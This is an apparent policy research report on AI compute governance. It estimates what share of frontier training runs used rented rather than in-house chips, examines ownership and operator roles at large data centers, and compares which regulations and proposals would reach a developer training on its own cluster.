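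Most runs of this size are probably missing from the comparison. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. The comparison includes only the four with usable public estimates. Growth in the compute behind leading models then slowed for a while, so the conservative projection may be closer, but even then more than half would be missing. Adding one unreported run as large as Astra would reduce the rented share from 55% to 37% if Google, Meta or SpaceXAI did it in-house, or increase it to 69% if Anthropic did it on rented chips.

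### Split runs and unreleased models

The tables treat each run as either fully rented or fully in-house, but some runs take place at several sites. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute for that model, so "we had to go to multicluster training". Ontiveros and colleagues report that Microsoft planned to connect its main AI regions with a very fast network, which would make such runs easier.

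Splitting a run affects F only when the developer combines rented chips with its own, not when it rents all the sites, as OpenAI did. Combining the two was rare among the 33 models, but it could become common now that Meta and Google also rent some capacity. Outsiders might not be able to tell how much of such a run was rented.

Epoch AI's data also omits models that the public doesn't know about. Epoch AI thinks developers usually reveal their largest models eventually, but often some time after training, so the newest runs are the most likely to be missing. Other large runs may never become public because the company abandons them or keeps the model for internal use. Llama 4 Behemoth is on the list only because Meta announced it before it was finished. Removing it would raise the rented share by FLOP from 45% to 47%.

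A developer that owns its cluster can keep a training run secret more easily than one that rents, since no cloud company has to know about it. If hidden runs therefore use owned chips more often than public ones do, the public record overstates the share of the largest runs that used rented chips. There is no good evidence on how large this effect is.

### A range for F

Probably between 50% and 70% of the largest training runs used rented chips, counting each run equally. The share would be 48% if all the doubtful cases classed as renters owned their chips, and 73% if all the doubtful cases classed as owners rented them.

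The range by FLOP is wider, about 30% to 65%. The main estimate is 45%, or 54% with the larger figure for GPT-4.5. Adding Grok 4 and Astra to the original list of models above 10^25 FLOP gives 57%. If all the doubtful renters owned their chips, Opus 4 was at the bottom of its range, and Google's four unestimated models were ten times as large as OpenAI's, the rented share would be 28%. Reversing each of those assumptions and using the larger GPT-4.5 figure gives 67%. It's unlikely that so many errors would all go in the same direction, but a large error in the estimate for Grok-3 alone would have almost as much effect.

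The labs' total compute gives a rough check on F. OpenAI and Anthropic had about 48% of the five largest labs' compute at the end of 2025. If every lab put the same fraction of its compute into final runs, F among the five would also be about 48%. The labs probably use different fractions, but this comparison doesn't suggest that F is near zero or 100%.

If we don't choose one measure, 30% to 70% is a fair range for F, and about half is the best single guess. That range is much narrower than the 0 to 100% that A alone allowed. It is also nearly the same as the estimate for A, one third to two thirds, so the public data don't show whether frontier developers rent more or less than other users of AI compute.

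## When does a cluster count as rented?

Estimating F means classifying each training run as rented or in-house. That is easy when one company owns the land, the building and the chips. At some of the newest sites, half a dozen companies split that ownership, so the classification depends on which one counts as the provider.

### The roles that "owner" hides

A data center's owner and landlord can be different companies, and its user may be a third. TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement*, a September 2025 contract for a data center in Hale County, Texas, names Aligned as the owner of the property and FS AB LLC as the landlord. The other parties are Google and Fluidstack, a neocloud. Anthropic is not a party, although the site is apparently Abernathy, one of five data centers that, according to Epoch AI, developers are building for Anthropic.

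The table separates seven roles that people often run together when they ask who owns a cluster.

| Role | What it contributes | Power over a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Landowner | The land | Almost none while the lease lasts |
| Builder | The building, power connection and cooling | Could cut the power if it still runs the building |
| Chip owner | The accelerators | Can take them back if the customer stops paying |
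| Lender | Money for the building or the chips | Can refuse to finance a cluster, but has little say once it is running |
| Operator | Staff who run the machines from day to day | Can see how much capacity the customer uses, and can disconnect it |
| Tenant | A promise to pay for the capacity | Can pass the capacity on to another company |
| Model developer | The training code and data | Decides what to run and when to stop |

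Lenders have the most influence before a cluster exists. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments came to about $895.4 billion in its November filing. Of this, $213.8 billion, or 24%, is for arrangements that someone can still terminate or that depend on conditions, such as whether the supplier can raise the money. Once the chips are running, a lender can usually act only if the borrower breaks the loan's terms.

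### Five clusters

#### Stargate Abilene

Crusoe, a data-center developer, built the Abilene campus in Texas. Oracle owns the chips and runs them as part of its cloud, and OpenAI is the tenant and model developer. Oracle could therefore see how much capacity OpenAI was using and could cut off its access. Crusoe could at most interrupt the power or cooling, which would stop a training run without revealing anything about it.

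Who built a site is a poor guide to who will use it. Epoch AI's June 2026 list also includes a "Crusoe Abilene Expansion", due to open in 2027, with Microsoft as both chip owner and user. If Microsoft trains its own model there, the run will be in-house, even though Crusoe also built the site that OpenAI rents.

#### Anthropic's leased TPUs

Anthropic is adding more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs without buying them or renting them from a cloud company. Instead, it leases them from AI XPV Platform, a company created for this one transaction. Such a company is called a special purpose vehicle. Epoch AI describes how the arrangement works:

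1. Anthropic commits to lease the chips for five years.
2. On the strength of that promise, investors led by funds that Apollo manages agree to lend the vehicle $34.5 billion.
3. The vehicle draws the money in about 16 stages, buys racks of TPUs as they arrive, and leases them to Anthropic.
4. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and repay the loans. If it stops paying, the racks serve as collateral.

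Broadcom supports $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it must cover what the lenders of that $30 billion are still owed, reportedly up to $29 billion. Most of the supported debt pays 5.75% interest, compared with 8.5% for the unsupported $4.5 billion. Broadcom's promise explains only part of that gap, because the supported lenders are also first in line for repayment.

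The buildings have separate owners and lenders. At each of five sites, a project company borrows to build the data center and leases it to Fluidstack, which provides the space and operating services to Anthropic. The sites will have 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, financed with about $15.2 billion of debt. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent, and at one site, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can also take over Fluidstack's lease. Hut 8 is the builder in Louisiana and signed a 15-year, $7 billion lease with Fluidstack, according to ICT Business' *Anthropic Signs New US Data Center Power Deal*. Fluidstack will manage the clusters there.

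Fluidstack is the only outside party with day-to-day access to the machines. It could disconnect them, but it may see less of a training run than Oracle would at Abilene, because a customer that leases chips directly can run more of the software itself. The operator might then see little more than power use and network traffic. AI XPV Platform holds the racks and the debt but appears to have no part in running the chips or the sites. Broadcom and Google can step in only after a missed payment, so they couldn't step in if a developer trained an unlicensed model but paid its bills on time.

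The arrangement is already in use and will probably spread. By August 2026 the first racks were being installed, and Epoch AI expected the vehicle to have drawn about $24 billion by summer 2027. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first data center under the "Anthropic Direct" plan opened in 2026. Forlini puts Anthropic's rent under the plan at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Broadcom will also lend Anthropic money for the rent, through notes on which the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Other operators are joining. Macquarie (2026) announced Theseus Infrastructure, a company that will develop and operate sites and lease them to Anthropic. Funds managed by Macquarie will own it jointly with GIC, a Singapore government investment fund.

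#### SpaceXAI's outside investors

Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX trains its models in data centers it runs itself, but outside investors own part of some of these SpaceXAI sites. Epoch AI notes that joint ventures and special purpose vehicles hold some of the compute it attributes to xAI. SpaceWar reports a separate "compute lease" under which SpaceX will pay about $20.2 billion to Valor, a firm run by Antonio Gracias, who sits on SpaceX's board.

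Gracias sits on SpaceX's board but does not control the company, so Valor is an outside company that SpaceX pays to use chips. In that respect Valor resembles AI XPV Platform, but SpaceX's own staff run its data centers, so no outside company has the day-to-day access that Fluidstack has at Anthropic's sites. Investors could presumably reclaim their property after a default, but that would not let a regulator stop a training run.

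SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats the purchase as a transaction between companies under common control, because Elon Musk controlled both. Since control did not change, xAI's in-house chips still count as in-house.

#### Colossus 1

Colossus 1 became rented capacity in May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. xAI had built it in 2024 to train Grok, but Fortune (2026) reports that Grok did not attract enough use to fill it. The chips stayed in place and SpaceX still owned and operated them, but Anthropic replaced SpaceX's own lab as the model developer. SpaceX could now disconnect Anthropic, whereas no outside company could have stopped a training run there in 2025.

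Anthropic originally agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. The deal has since grown. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, compares the two companies' filings and finds that by October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which SpaceX expects to do in December. The total could reach $120.5 billion by 2029. Anthropic repeated these terms in a filing of November 10, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026).

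The capacity could also return to SpaceX's own use. Either company can cancel on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Since a large training run takes about 90 days, the same chips could host a rented run and an in-house run in the same year.

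According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 while outside customers used other parts of the complex. Labeling the whole site as rented or not rented would therefore misclassify some of the runs.

#### Google DeepMind

Google owns and operates the chips that DeepMind uses, and it employs the people who train models on them. It can see and stop any run, but a regulator would be asking Google to police itself. Google Cloud presumably has the staff and systems to monitor outside customers, but that doesn't help the regulator here, because DeepMind is not a customer with a contract that Google could suspend.

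Google can also shift chips between DeepMind and its cloud customers as demand changes, without a sale or lease to record the move. DeepMind may not keep training only on Google's own chips. If it trained a Gemini model on the GPUs that Google agreed to rent from SpaceX, the run would count as rented, and SpaceX could stop it.

### Three tests

These cases suggest three ways to decide whether a cluster is rented:

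- **Legal title.** A cluster is rented if a company outside the developer's corporate group owns the chips.
- **Operational control.** A cluster is rented if an outside company runs the machines and could disconnect the developer from them.
- **Unaffiliated provider.** A cluster is rented if the developer pays an unaffiliated company to use the chips.

| Cluster | Legal title | Operational control | Unaffiliated provider |
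|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Rented | Rented | Rented |
| Anthropic's leased TPUs | Rented | Unclear, since Fluidstack operates the sites but Anthropic leases the chips directly | Rented |
| SpaceXAI's leased chips | Rented | In-house | Rented, unless SpaceX controls the company that leases them out |
| Colossus 1 since May 2026 | Rented | Rented | Rented |
| DeepMind on Google's chips | In-house | In-house | In-house |

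The three tests give the same result for an ordinary cloud contract and for a company using its own chips, but different results when a vehicle or an outside investor owns the chips without running them.

SpaceXAI's leased chips also show a flaw in the working definitions, which count them as both rented and in-house capacity. They are rented because SpaceX pays an outside company to use them, but in-house because SpaceX controls them. One criterion has to take priority, and Epoch AI already gives priority to control in its data. It says that it attributes ownership "informally", to describe which companies control the world's compute, and it credits jointly owned chips to xAI. We follow Epoch AI in counting SpaceXAI's chips as in-house.

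A single "owner" column can still mislead. Epoch AI's June list names Fluidstack as the owner of Lake Mariner, but Fluidstack is better described as the operator. Project companies set up by the builder, TeraWulf, own the buildings, and AI XPV Platform owns any racks there that it has bought for Anthropic.

### What each test does to the 48%

The table shows what the 48% rented share of the five largest labs' compute at the end of 2025 becomes under each test, and under some stricter and looser versions of the tests.

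| Definition of rented | Rented share of the five labs' compute |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the developer chooses which jobs to run | 0% |
| The developer pays a company that holds no stake in it | 28% or less |
| An outside company operates the chips | 48% |
| The developer pays an unaffiliated company | 48–58% |
| A company outside the developer's group owns the chips | 48–58% |
| Anyone other than the lab itself owns the chips | 74% or more |

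"Control" needs a careful definition, as the zero in the first row shows. If it meant choosing which jobs run, no cluster would count as rented, because cloud customers choose their own jobs.

The 58% is an upper limit that assumes outside investors owned every chip SpaceXAI used. They probably owned far fewer. If they owned all of Colossus 2, which had about 280,000 H100e at the end of 2025, the share would be 52%.

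The second row depends on what "unaffiliated" means. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and supply most of its compute. If any investment made two companies affiliates, Anthropic's chips would no longer count as rented, and the share would fall from 48% to 28%. Microsoft has also invested in OpenAI, so excluding the chips OpenAI rents from it would lower the share further.

The working definition of "unaffiliated" depends instead on control, which these investors don't have. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares with no ordinary voting rights. After the stock-market listing, a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will choose a majority of the board. Rijo adds that Amazon's stake may not exceed 12%.

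In the last row, DeepMind counts as a separate company from Google. This would add DeepMind's 1.58 million H100e to the rented total, even though no outside company could stop a run on that compute. Legal title is therefore a useful test only if a lab and its parent count as one owner.

So far, the three main tests give similar results because most of the labs' rented chips at the end of 2025 came from ordinary cloud contracts. Anthropic's leased TPUs will change that. If Anthropic had already had a gigawatt of them (about 1.4 million H100e) at the end of 2025, with nothing else changed, the five labs would have used about 7.5 million H100e. The rented share would have been 58% if the leased TPUs counted as rented and 39% if they counted as in-house. Under the operational test, which figure applies depends entirely on how much of the on-site work Fluidstack does.

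Colossus 1 has a smaller effect. Moving its roughly 280,000 H100e from SpaceXAI to Anthropic raises the share from 48% to 52% under all three tests.

### Counting future runs

The choice of test could change a count of runs even more. Suppose that in 2027 OpenAI trains a model at Abilene, Anthropic on its leased TPUs, SpaceXAI on chips it leases from outside investors, and DeepMind on Google's chips. If the four runs are the same size, F is 75% by legal title. It is also 75% under the provider test, or 50% if SpaceX controls the company that leases out the chips. Under the operational test, it is either 25% or 50%, depending on Fluidstack's role.

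Anthropic's runs have probably been easier to classify until now. Anthropic (2026) called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner in April, and a run on Amazon's clusters is rented under all three tests. But Anthropic says it wants to replace expensive short-term compute with capacity from its Direct plan. Cape Fear Advisors assumes the SpaceX contract would end first. Anthropic would then be replacing a clearly rented cluster with one on which the tests give different results. The same problem could arise with Meta, since Epoch AI expects outside investors to own part of Meta's planned Hyperion data center.

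Any count also has to use the arrangement in force during the run. Epoch AI's June list names Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in every entry back to August 2024, apparently because it records only the current user. Matching Grok-3 to that list would misclassify it as a rented run. Because Grok-3 is so large, that error alone would raise the rented share of FLOP among the 33 models from 45% to 82%.

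A useful record of each future training run would name the chip owner, the operator and the developer, and give the training dates. Anyone could then apply whichever test of renting suited their question. A run that used several clusters would need a separate entry for each cluster.

### Which test suits enforcement?

Operational control is the best test for enforcement through cloud companies, because it identifies someone outside the developer who could stop a run. The legal owner often can't stop one. AI XPV Platform, for example, owns Anthropic's racks, but it exists to hold a lease and repay loans. The provider test has a similar weakness, since it can count an investor that merely finances SpaceX's chips as if it were a cloud company.

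Even so, an operator that can stop a training run may not be able to recognise one. Fluidstack could cut the power to a cluster, but it might not know whether Anthropic was training a new model or answering customers' questions. A regulator would need to ask separately what the operator can see and what it can switch off.

Operators also see only their own part of a developer's work. Forlini reports that Anthropic has built software to distribute its workloads among several cloud companies and four families of chips. Each supplier can learn something about Anthropic's needs, and the prospectus warns investors that suppliers could use this knowledge to compete with it. But a supplier may not see enough to add up the computing used for one model, particularly if pre-training and reinforcement learning take place on different clouds.

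The test also doesn't measure whether an operator would want to act. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, about $5 billion. SpaceX would lose that revenue if it cut the customer off, but it would also hurt a competitor. Google's interests are just as mixed. It supplies Anthropic with compute, owns part of it, competes with it, and would have to cover some of the rent if Fluidstack stopped paying. A regulator who relied on either company would have to make ignoring an order more expensive than losing the customer.

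## Which rules reach a run on the developer's own cluster?

Whether a rule reaches a run on the developer's own chips depends mainly on who the rule applies to. A rule about cloud companies' customers would have covered about 48% of the five largest labs' compute at the end of 2025, while a rule about everyone who operates a large cluster would have covered all of it. The main US measures on cloud computing would cover almost none of it, because they concern foreign users and all five labs belong to American companies.

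### Four designs

Suppose a law requires certain companies to check who is training large models on their chips and to stop anyone without a licence. The narrowest version covers cloud companies only when they serve outside customers. A broader version also covers those companies' own training. A third covers any company that rents out AI chips, even if it isn't a cloud company in the usual sense, and includes that company's own training. The broadest version covers everyone who operates a large cluster, with or without customers.

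| Whom the rule binds | Labs it adds | Share of the five labs' compute, December 2025 | Share of their models, by count | Share of their models, by FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies, for outside customers only | OpenAI and Anthropic | 48% | 61% | 43% |
| Cloud companies, including their own use | Google DeepMind | 74% | 87% | 49% |
| Every company that rents out AI compute, including its own use | SpaceXAI | 84% | 91% | 92% |
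| Every operator of a large cluster | Meta | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns show how much shares of training runs can differ from the compute column. Those two columns cover the 23 models above 10^25 FLOP that the five labs had released or announced by mid-2025. Adding DeepMind raises coverage of models by 26 percentage points but coverage of FLOP by only six, partly because four of Google's six models have no compute estimate. Adding SpaceXAI raises coverage of models by four points and coverage of FLOP by 43, all because of Grok-3.

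Coverage under the third design depends on which companies rent out chips. SpaceX wasn't selling capacity in December 2025, so the design would have covered only 74% then. SpaceX started renting out chips in May 2026, which would bring its own training under the rule. If Meta also began selling capacity, coverage would reach 100%. But SpaceX could remove its own training from coverage by ending its rental contracts, even if it kept training the same models on the same chips.

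The narrowest rule also depends on how it defines a cloud company. If the definition left out SpaceX, the rule would miss Anthropic's work at Colossus 1.

### Rules about customers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a version of the narrowest design, based on the rules for banks. Before a customer crossed a set compute threshold, the supplier would have to identify the customer and its owners and get an outline of what the computing was for. The supplier would also have to keep records, report customers who matched a high-risk profile, and refuse service to anyone the government had barred. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached at the time.

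Suppliers could apply such a threshold without looking at a customer's code, because they bill by the hour for each chip. Reaching California's threshold of 10^26 operations would take about 28 million H100-hours at the chip's full 16-bit speed, or about 70 million at a more realistic 40% of that speed. A supplier that had billed a customer for only 10 million H100-hours would know that the customer hadn't reached the threshold on the supplier's chips. At 70 million, it would have good reason to ask questions, although the customer might have used the time for inference.

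A customer could try to hide a large run by splitting it among several suppliers. Bank customers split their transactions in a similar way after US law made banks report those above $10,000 in a day. Egan and Heim suggest that suppliers share information to catch this, but they note that antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other.

They thought it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor and record their own use of in-house compute, but left the question for further research.

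The US government took up the idea for foreign customers only. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules for cloud companies. According to Heim and colleagues, the rules would require these companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. Commerce proposed the rules in January 2024. They would have applied to any US company that offered customers computing power for running their own software, which would probably include SpaceX today. Commerce had not finalized the rules when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

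OpenAI and Anthropic are American customers, so the proposed rules would have covered none of their 48%. Heim and colleagues argued for extending the record keeping to domestic customers so the government could also spot risks at home.

More recent US measures address Chinese companies' ability to rent chips that export controls stop them from buying. Those controls had the opposite gap to a cloud rule, because they applied to chips a company bought but not to chips it rented. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not apply to computing power supplied through the cloud, and confirmed that position in 2014.

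Congress has considered closing the gap. The *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use of controlled chips over a network if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, and The Lobby's bill-tracking page lists it as pending in the Senate. A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries but not require them to, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

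BIS has meanwhile issued its own rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centers in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo, or to subsidiaries of those companies.

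The threshold is low compared with a frontier cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. The rule counts data centers that work as one together, so it is harder to avoid by spreading a customer over several sites. Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

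These measures depend more on the user's nationality than on who owns the cluster. The BIS rule covers compute provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which seems to include a foreign data center that the company runs for itself. The rule appears to leave out data centers inside the United States, since Wiley Rein describes it as covering foreign ones. ByteDance's reported training in Arizona would then fall outside the rule. The Remote Access Security Act could cover that training, because the bill applies to foreign persons who use the chips remotely, wherever the chips are.

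### Rules about clusters

Heim and colleagues' scheme matches the broadest of the four designs because it does not exempt internal use. They chose the term "compute provider" over "cloud provider" partly to include companies such as Meta that mainly supply themselves.

Separately from its cloud provisions, Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations also had to report on their training, security and safety tests. If Meta had trained such a model on its own cluster, it would have had to report both the model and the cluster. If OpenAI had trained one at a Microsoft site, OpenAI would have had to report the model and Microsoft the cluster. The order did not require a licence before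 training.

Whether a rule covers a cluster can depend on how the rule measures size. The order's threshold was 10^20 operations a second in a single data center with fast networking between the machines. That is about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision but only half as many at 8-bit, and the order didn't specify which to use. Colossus opened with 100,000 H100s, so it would have been just below the threshold at 16-bit and far above it at 8-bit.

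A company could also avoid a single-site threshold by building several clusters just under the limit and training across them. OpenAI has already trained across clusters, for GPT-4.5. A threshold that counted linked sites together, as the BIS rule does, would cover this case.

Under one draft international agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the size of training runs using FLOP thresholds. It would verify compliance by tracking AI chips across borders and checking how their owners use them. The cap would apply to runs on a cluster whether its owner used it or rented it out. But the agreement aims to halt dangerous advances rather than license them, and it would require far more cooperation between the two governments than a domestic cloud rule would.

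### Rules about developers

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to the developer, whoever owns the chips. The EU law covers companies that place general-purpose models on the European market. A developer whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model kept purely for internal use may fall outside the law.

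SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers some risks from unreleased models. Its effect outside California may depend on how the state applies it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will influence AI governance elsewhere in the US and abroad.

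Neither law requires a developer to get permission before starting a run. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while the largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic's chief executive wants stronger legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself and how fast the industry as a whole may move (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The government could block a company from training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as from selling it, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton 2026). Amodei would restrict access to data centers only for China, so the proposal would regulate American developers directly and use data-center operators to control foreign ones.

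The table compares the main rules and proposals by whether they would reach an American lab.

| Rule or proposal | Lab on rented chips | Lab on its own cluster | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme | Yes | Left open | Proposed in 2023 |
| Heim and colleagues' scheme | Yes | Yes | Proposed in 2024 |
| Executive Order 14110, cloud provisions | No, foreign customers only | No | Revoked in 2025 |
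| Executive Order 14110, developer and cluster provisions | Yes | Yes | Revoked in 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | No, foreign persons only | No, foreign persons only | Passed by the House |
| BIS rule on remote access | No, Chinese and other listed companies only | No | In force since November 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes, for models on the EU market | In force |
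| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | In force |
| Amodei's principles | Yes | Yes | Proposed in November 2026 |
| Draft international agreement | Yes | Yes | Draft |

### What is lost when the supplier is also the developer?

Extending a cloud rule to in-house use raises its coverage from 48% to 74% or more, but the added runs still have no outside supplier. Under all four designs, unaffiliated companies supply 48% of the five labs' compute, and the law would rely on companies to police themselves for the rest.

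Some of what a compute supplier does for a regulator also works in-house. Google can secure a data center for DeepMind as well as it can for Anthropic. But record keeping, verification and enforcement are much less useful when the supplier and the developer are the same company.

Billing is a good source of records because the supplier and the customer have opposing interests. The supplier loses money if it undercounts chip-hours, and the customer will dispute an overcount. Google presumably logs DeepMind's use for its own planning, but no customer or supplier would have a reason to object if the log understated the size of a run. A regulator who asked for the log would be relying on self-reporting, which Heim and colleagues consider unreliable because developers have growing incentives to obscure what they are doing.

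Verifying a customer's identity achieves nothing when the customer is another part of the same company. The supplier could still check whether a run exceeded its licensed size, but its staff would be checking their colleagues' work and reporting any violation to managers who might have approved the run.

Enforcement weakens most when a developer trains on its own cluster, because the developer would have to stop its own run. Heim and colleagues compare compute suppliers with airlines, which have to verify passengers' identities and deny boarding to some of them. An airline that turns a passenger away loses a fare, and a cloud company that cuts off a large customer loses revenue but can replace that customer with another. A developer that stops its own training run could lose its next model, months of work and an advantage over its competitors.

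An independent supplier won't necessarily enforce the rules, as the history of banking shows. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985. A large enough penalty might also persuade a company to report its own runs, but the regulator would first have to discover a violation, which is harder when all the evidence is inside one company.

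When a developer owns its cluster, the outside company with the most leverage may be the chip seller. Nvidia could refuse to supply Meta or SpaceX if either lacked a licence. But a seller loses most of its leverage once it delivers the chips. Egan and Heim point out that an exporter can't take chips back or control how the buyer uses them, while a cloud company can suspend access at any time. Refusing to sell would also affect Google less, because it designs its own accelerators.

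### Can inspection and licensing fill the gap?

Governments can regulate a developer without going through a cloud company. They could license the developer and send inspectors to its offices and data centers, whoever owns the chips. This would solve much of the information problem, but the regulator would have no outside company that could quickly cut off a run.

Heim and colleagues note that without access to a customer's code and data, a cloud company can't currently verify what kind of data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Amodei's embedded evaluators should be able to check some of these things, since Stanton says they would have "roughly employee-like access" to a company's safety practices and risk controls.

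In-house training may even be easier to inspect in one respect, because one company holds all the records instead of several suppliers each holding some of them. At Google, an inspector with full access could add up DeepMind's computing work across every site.

Stopping a run is harder because the developer's staff still control the machines, even if an inspector reports a violation and a government orders the developer to stop. Most American companies would probably obey, since their assets and executives are within reach of the courts. The bigger risk is that the order comes too late. If SpaceX used all 1.48 million H100e at Colossus 2 for one job at 40% of peak speed, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in two days and 10^27 in about 20. Amodei wants decisions to block a run to follow a well-defined administrative process, which could easily take longer than that.

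Requiring approval before training begins would avoid the delay. Amodei's principles come close to this, since they would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model. With an approval rule, an inspector would only have to confirm that a run had approval and stayed within its limits. This would still depend on developers declaring their runs, so the inspector would also need a way to detect undeclared ones, and power use and the cluster's logs could help with that.

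Good inspectors may also be hard to find. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* favors limiting the risk each company may create, for example to less than a 1% existential risk per month, with independent assessors enforcing the limit. The paper calls this its best guess at the ideal system, but warns that such a system would take longer to prepare and might be difficult to run competently. Assessors would have to quantify a risk that experts disagree about. Checking a cloud bill against a licence is much simpler, though it reveals less.

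For now, embedded evaluation is voluntary. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that a White House accord encourages similar steps across the industry. But Anthropic rents nearly all its compute, so most of its runs already involve an outside supplier. Embedded evaluators would add more at Google, Meta and SpaceX, whose in-house runs have no outside supplier. Amodei argues that the rules should be compulsory because a single company's defection could endanger the public, and under a voluntary scheme that company can decline to take part.

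## When is the share of all compute the better figure?

A regulator doesn't need a cloud company's help to find Google, Meta or SpaceX, and could license all three directly, whoever owns their chips. Finding an unknown developer is harder, and A is a better guide than F for that purpose.

A is also a close estimate of the rented share of all AI compute outside frontier runs. Frontier runs use only about 3% of AI compute, so F has little effect on A, which is also why A is a poor guide to F. If A is 50%, the rented share of the other 97% must be between 48.5% and 51.5%, whatever F is.

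### Unknown developers

A new developer has to rent chips, buy them or smuggle them, and renting takes far less money up front. A run of 10^26 FLOP (California's threshold) would take 29,000 H100s about 100 days at 40% of peak speed. Renting them for those 70 million GPU-hours would cost $105 million to $210 million, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A new data center with the same computing capacity would cost roughly $900 million, based on Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

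A newcomer is therefore likely to rent from a cloud company. A probably understates this likelihood, because it includes chips that no newcomer could get, such as those in Meta's advertising system. If we exclude the chips that the five hyperscalers and SpaceXAI kept for themselves at the end of 2025, customers rented between 70% and 92% of the rest, compared with 33% to 62% of all chips sold. The 70% to 92% range is as rough as the range for A, since it relies on the same assumptions about unnamed owners and Chinese companies.

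A developer who wanted to hide could look for a supplier that doesn't check, so even 92% coverage would give a regulator less than a 92% chance of catching them. The 29,000 H100s are only about 0.2% of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, so one careless neocloud might be able to supply them all.

Some chips are also beyond the reach of a US regulator. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and the rest elsewhere. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

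### Inference and smaller models

F leaves out inference, which uses far more compute than final training runs do. OpenAI used about half its compute for inference in 2025. Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending implies about 40% for Anthropic, which spent $2.7 billion on inference compute and $4.1 billion on R&D compute. A regulator worried about very large numbers of AI agents would care more about inference than about who trained the model.

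The company that runs a model isn't always the one that trained it. Microsoft serves OpenAI's models to its own customers, using compute that Epoch AI thinks could equal up to a quarter of OpenAI's fleet. OpenAI may have no operational control over those chips, so a rule on inference would have to apply to Microsoft as well.

A is only an approximate guide to inference because it measures chips by their peak 8-bit speed, while inference also depends on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e figures therefore understate how much newer chips contribute to inference. If rented fleets are newer than in-house ones, A understates the rented share of inference capacity.

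Total inference capacity is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* finds that the chips available in late 2025 could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running a model like Kimi K2.6, depending on the length of the requests.

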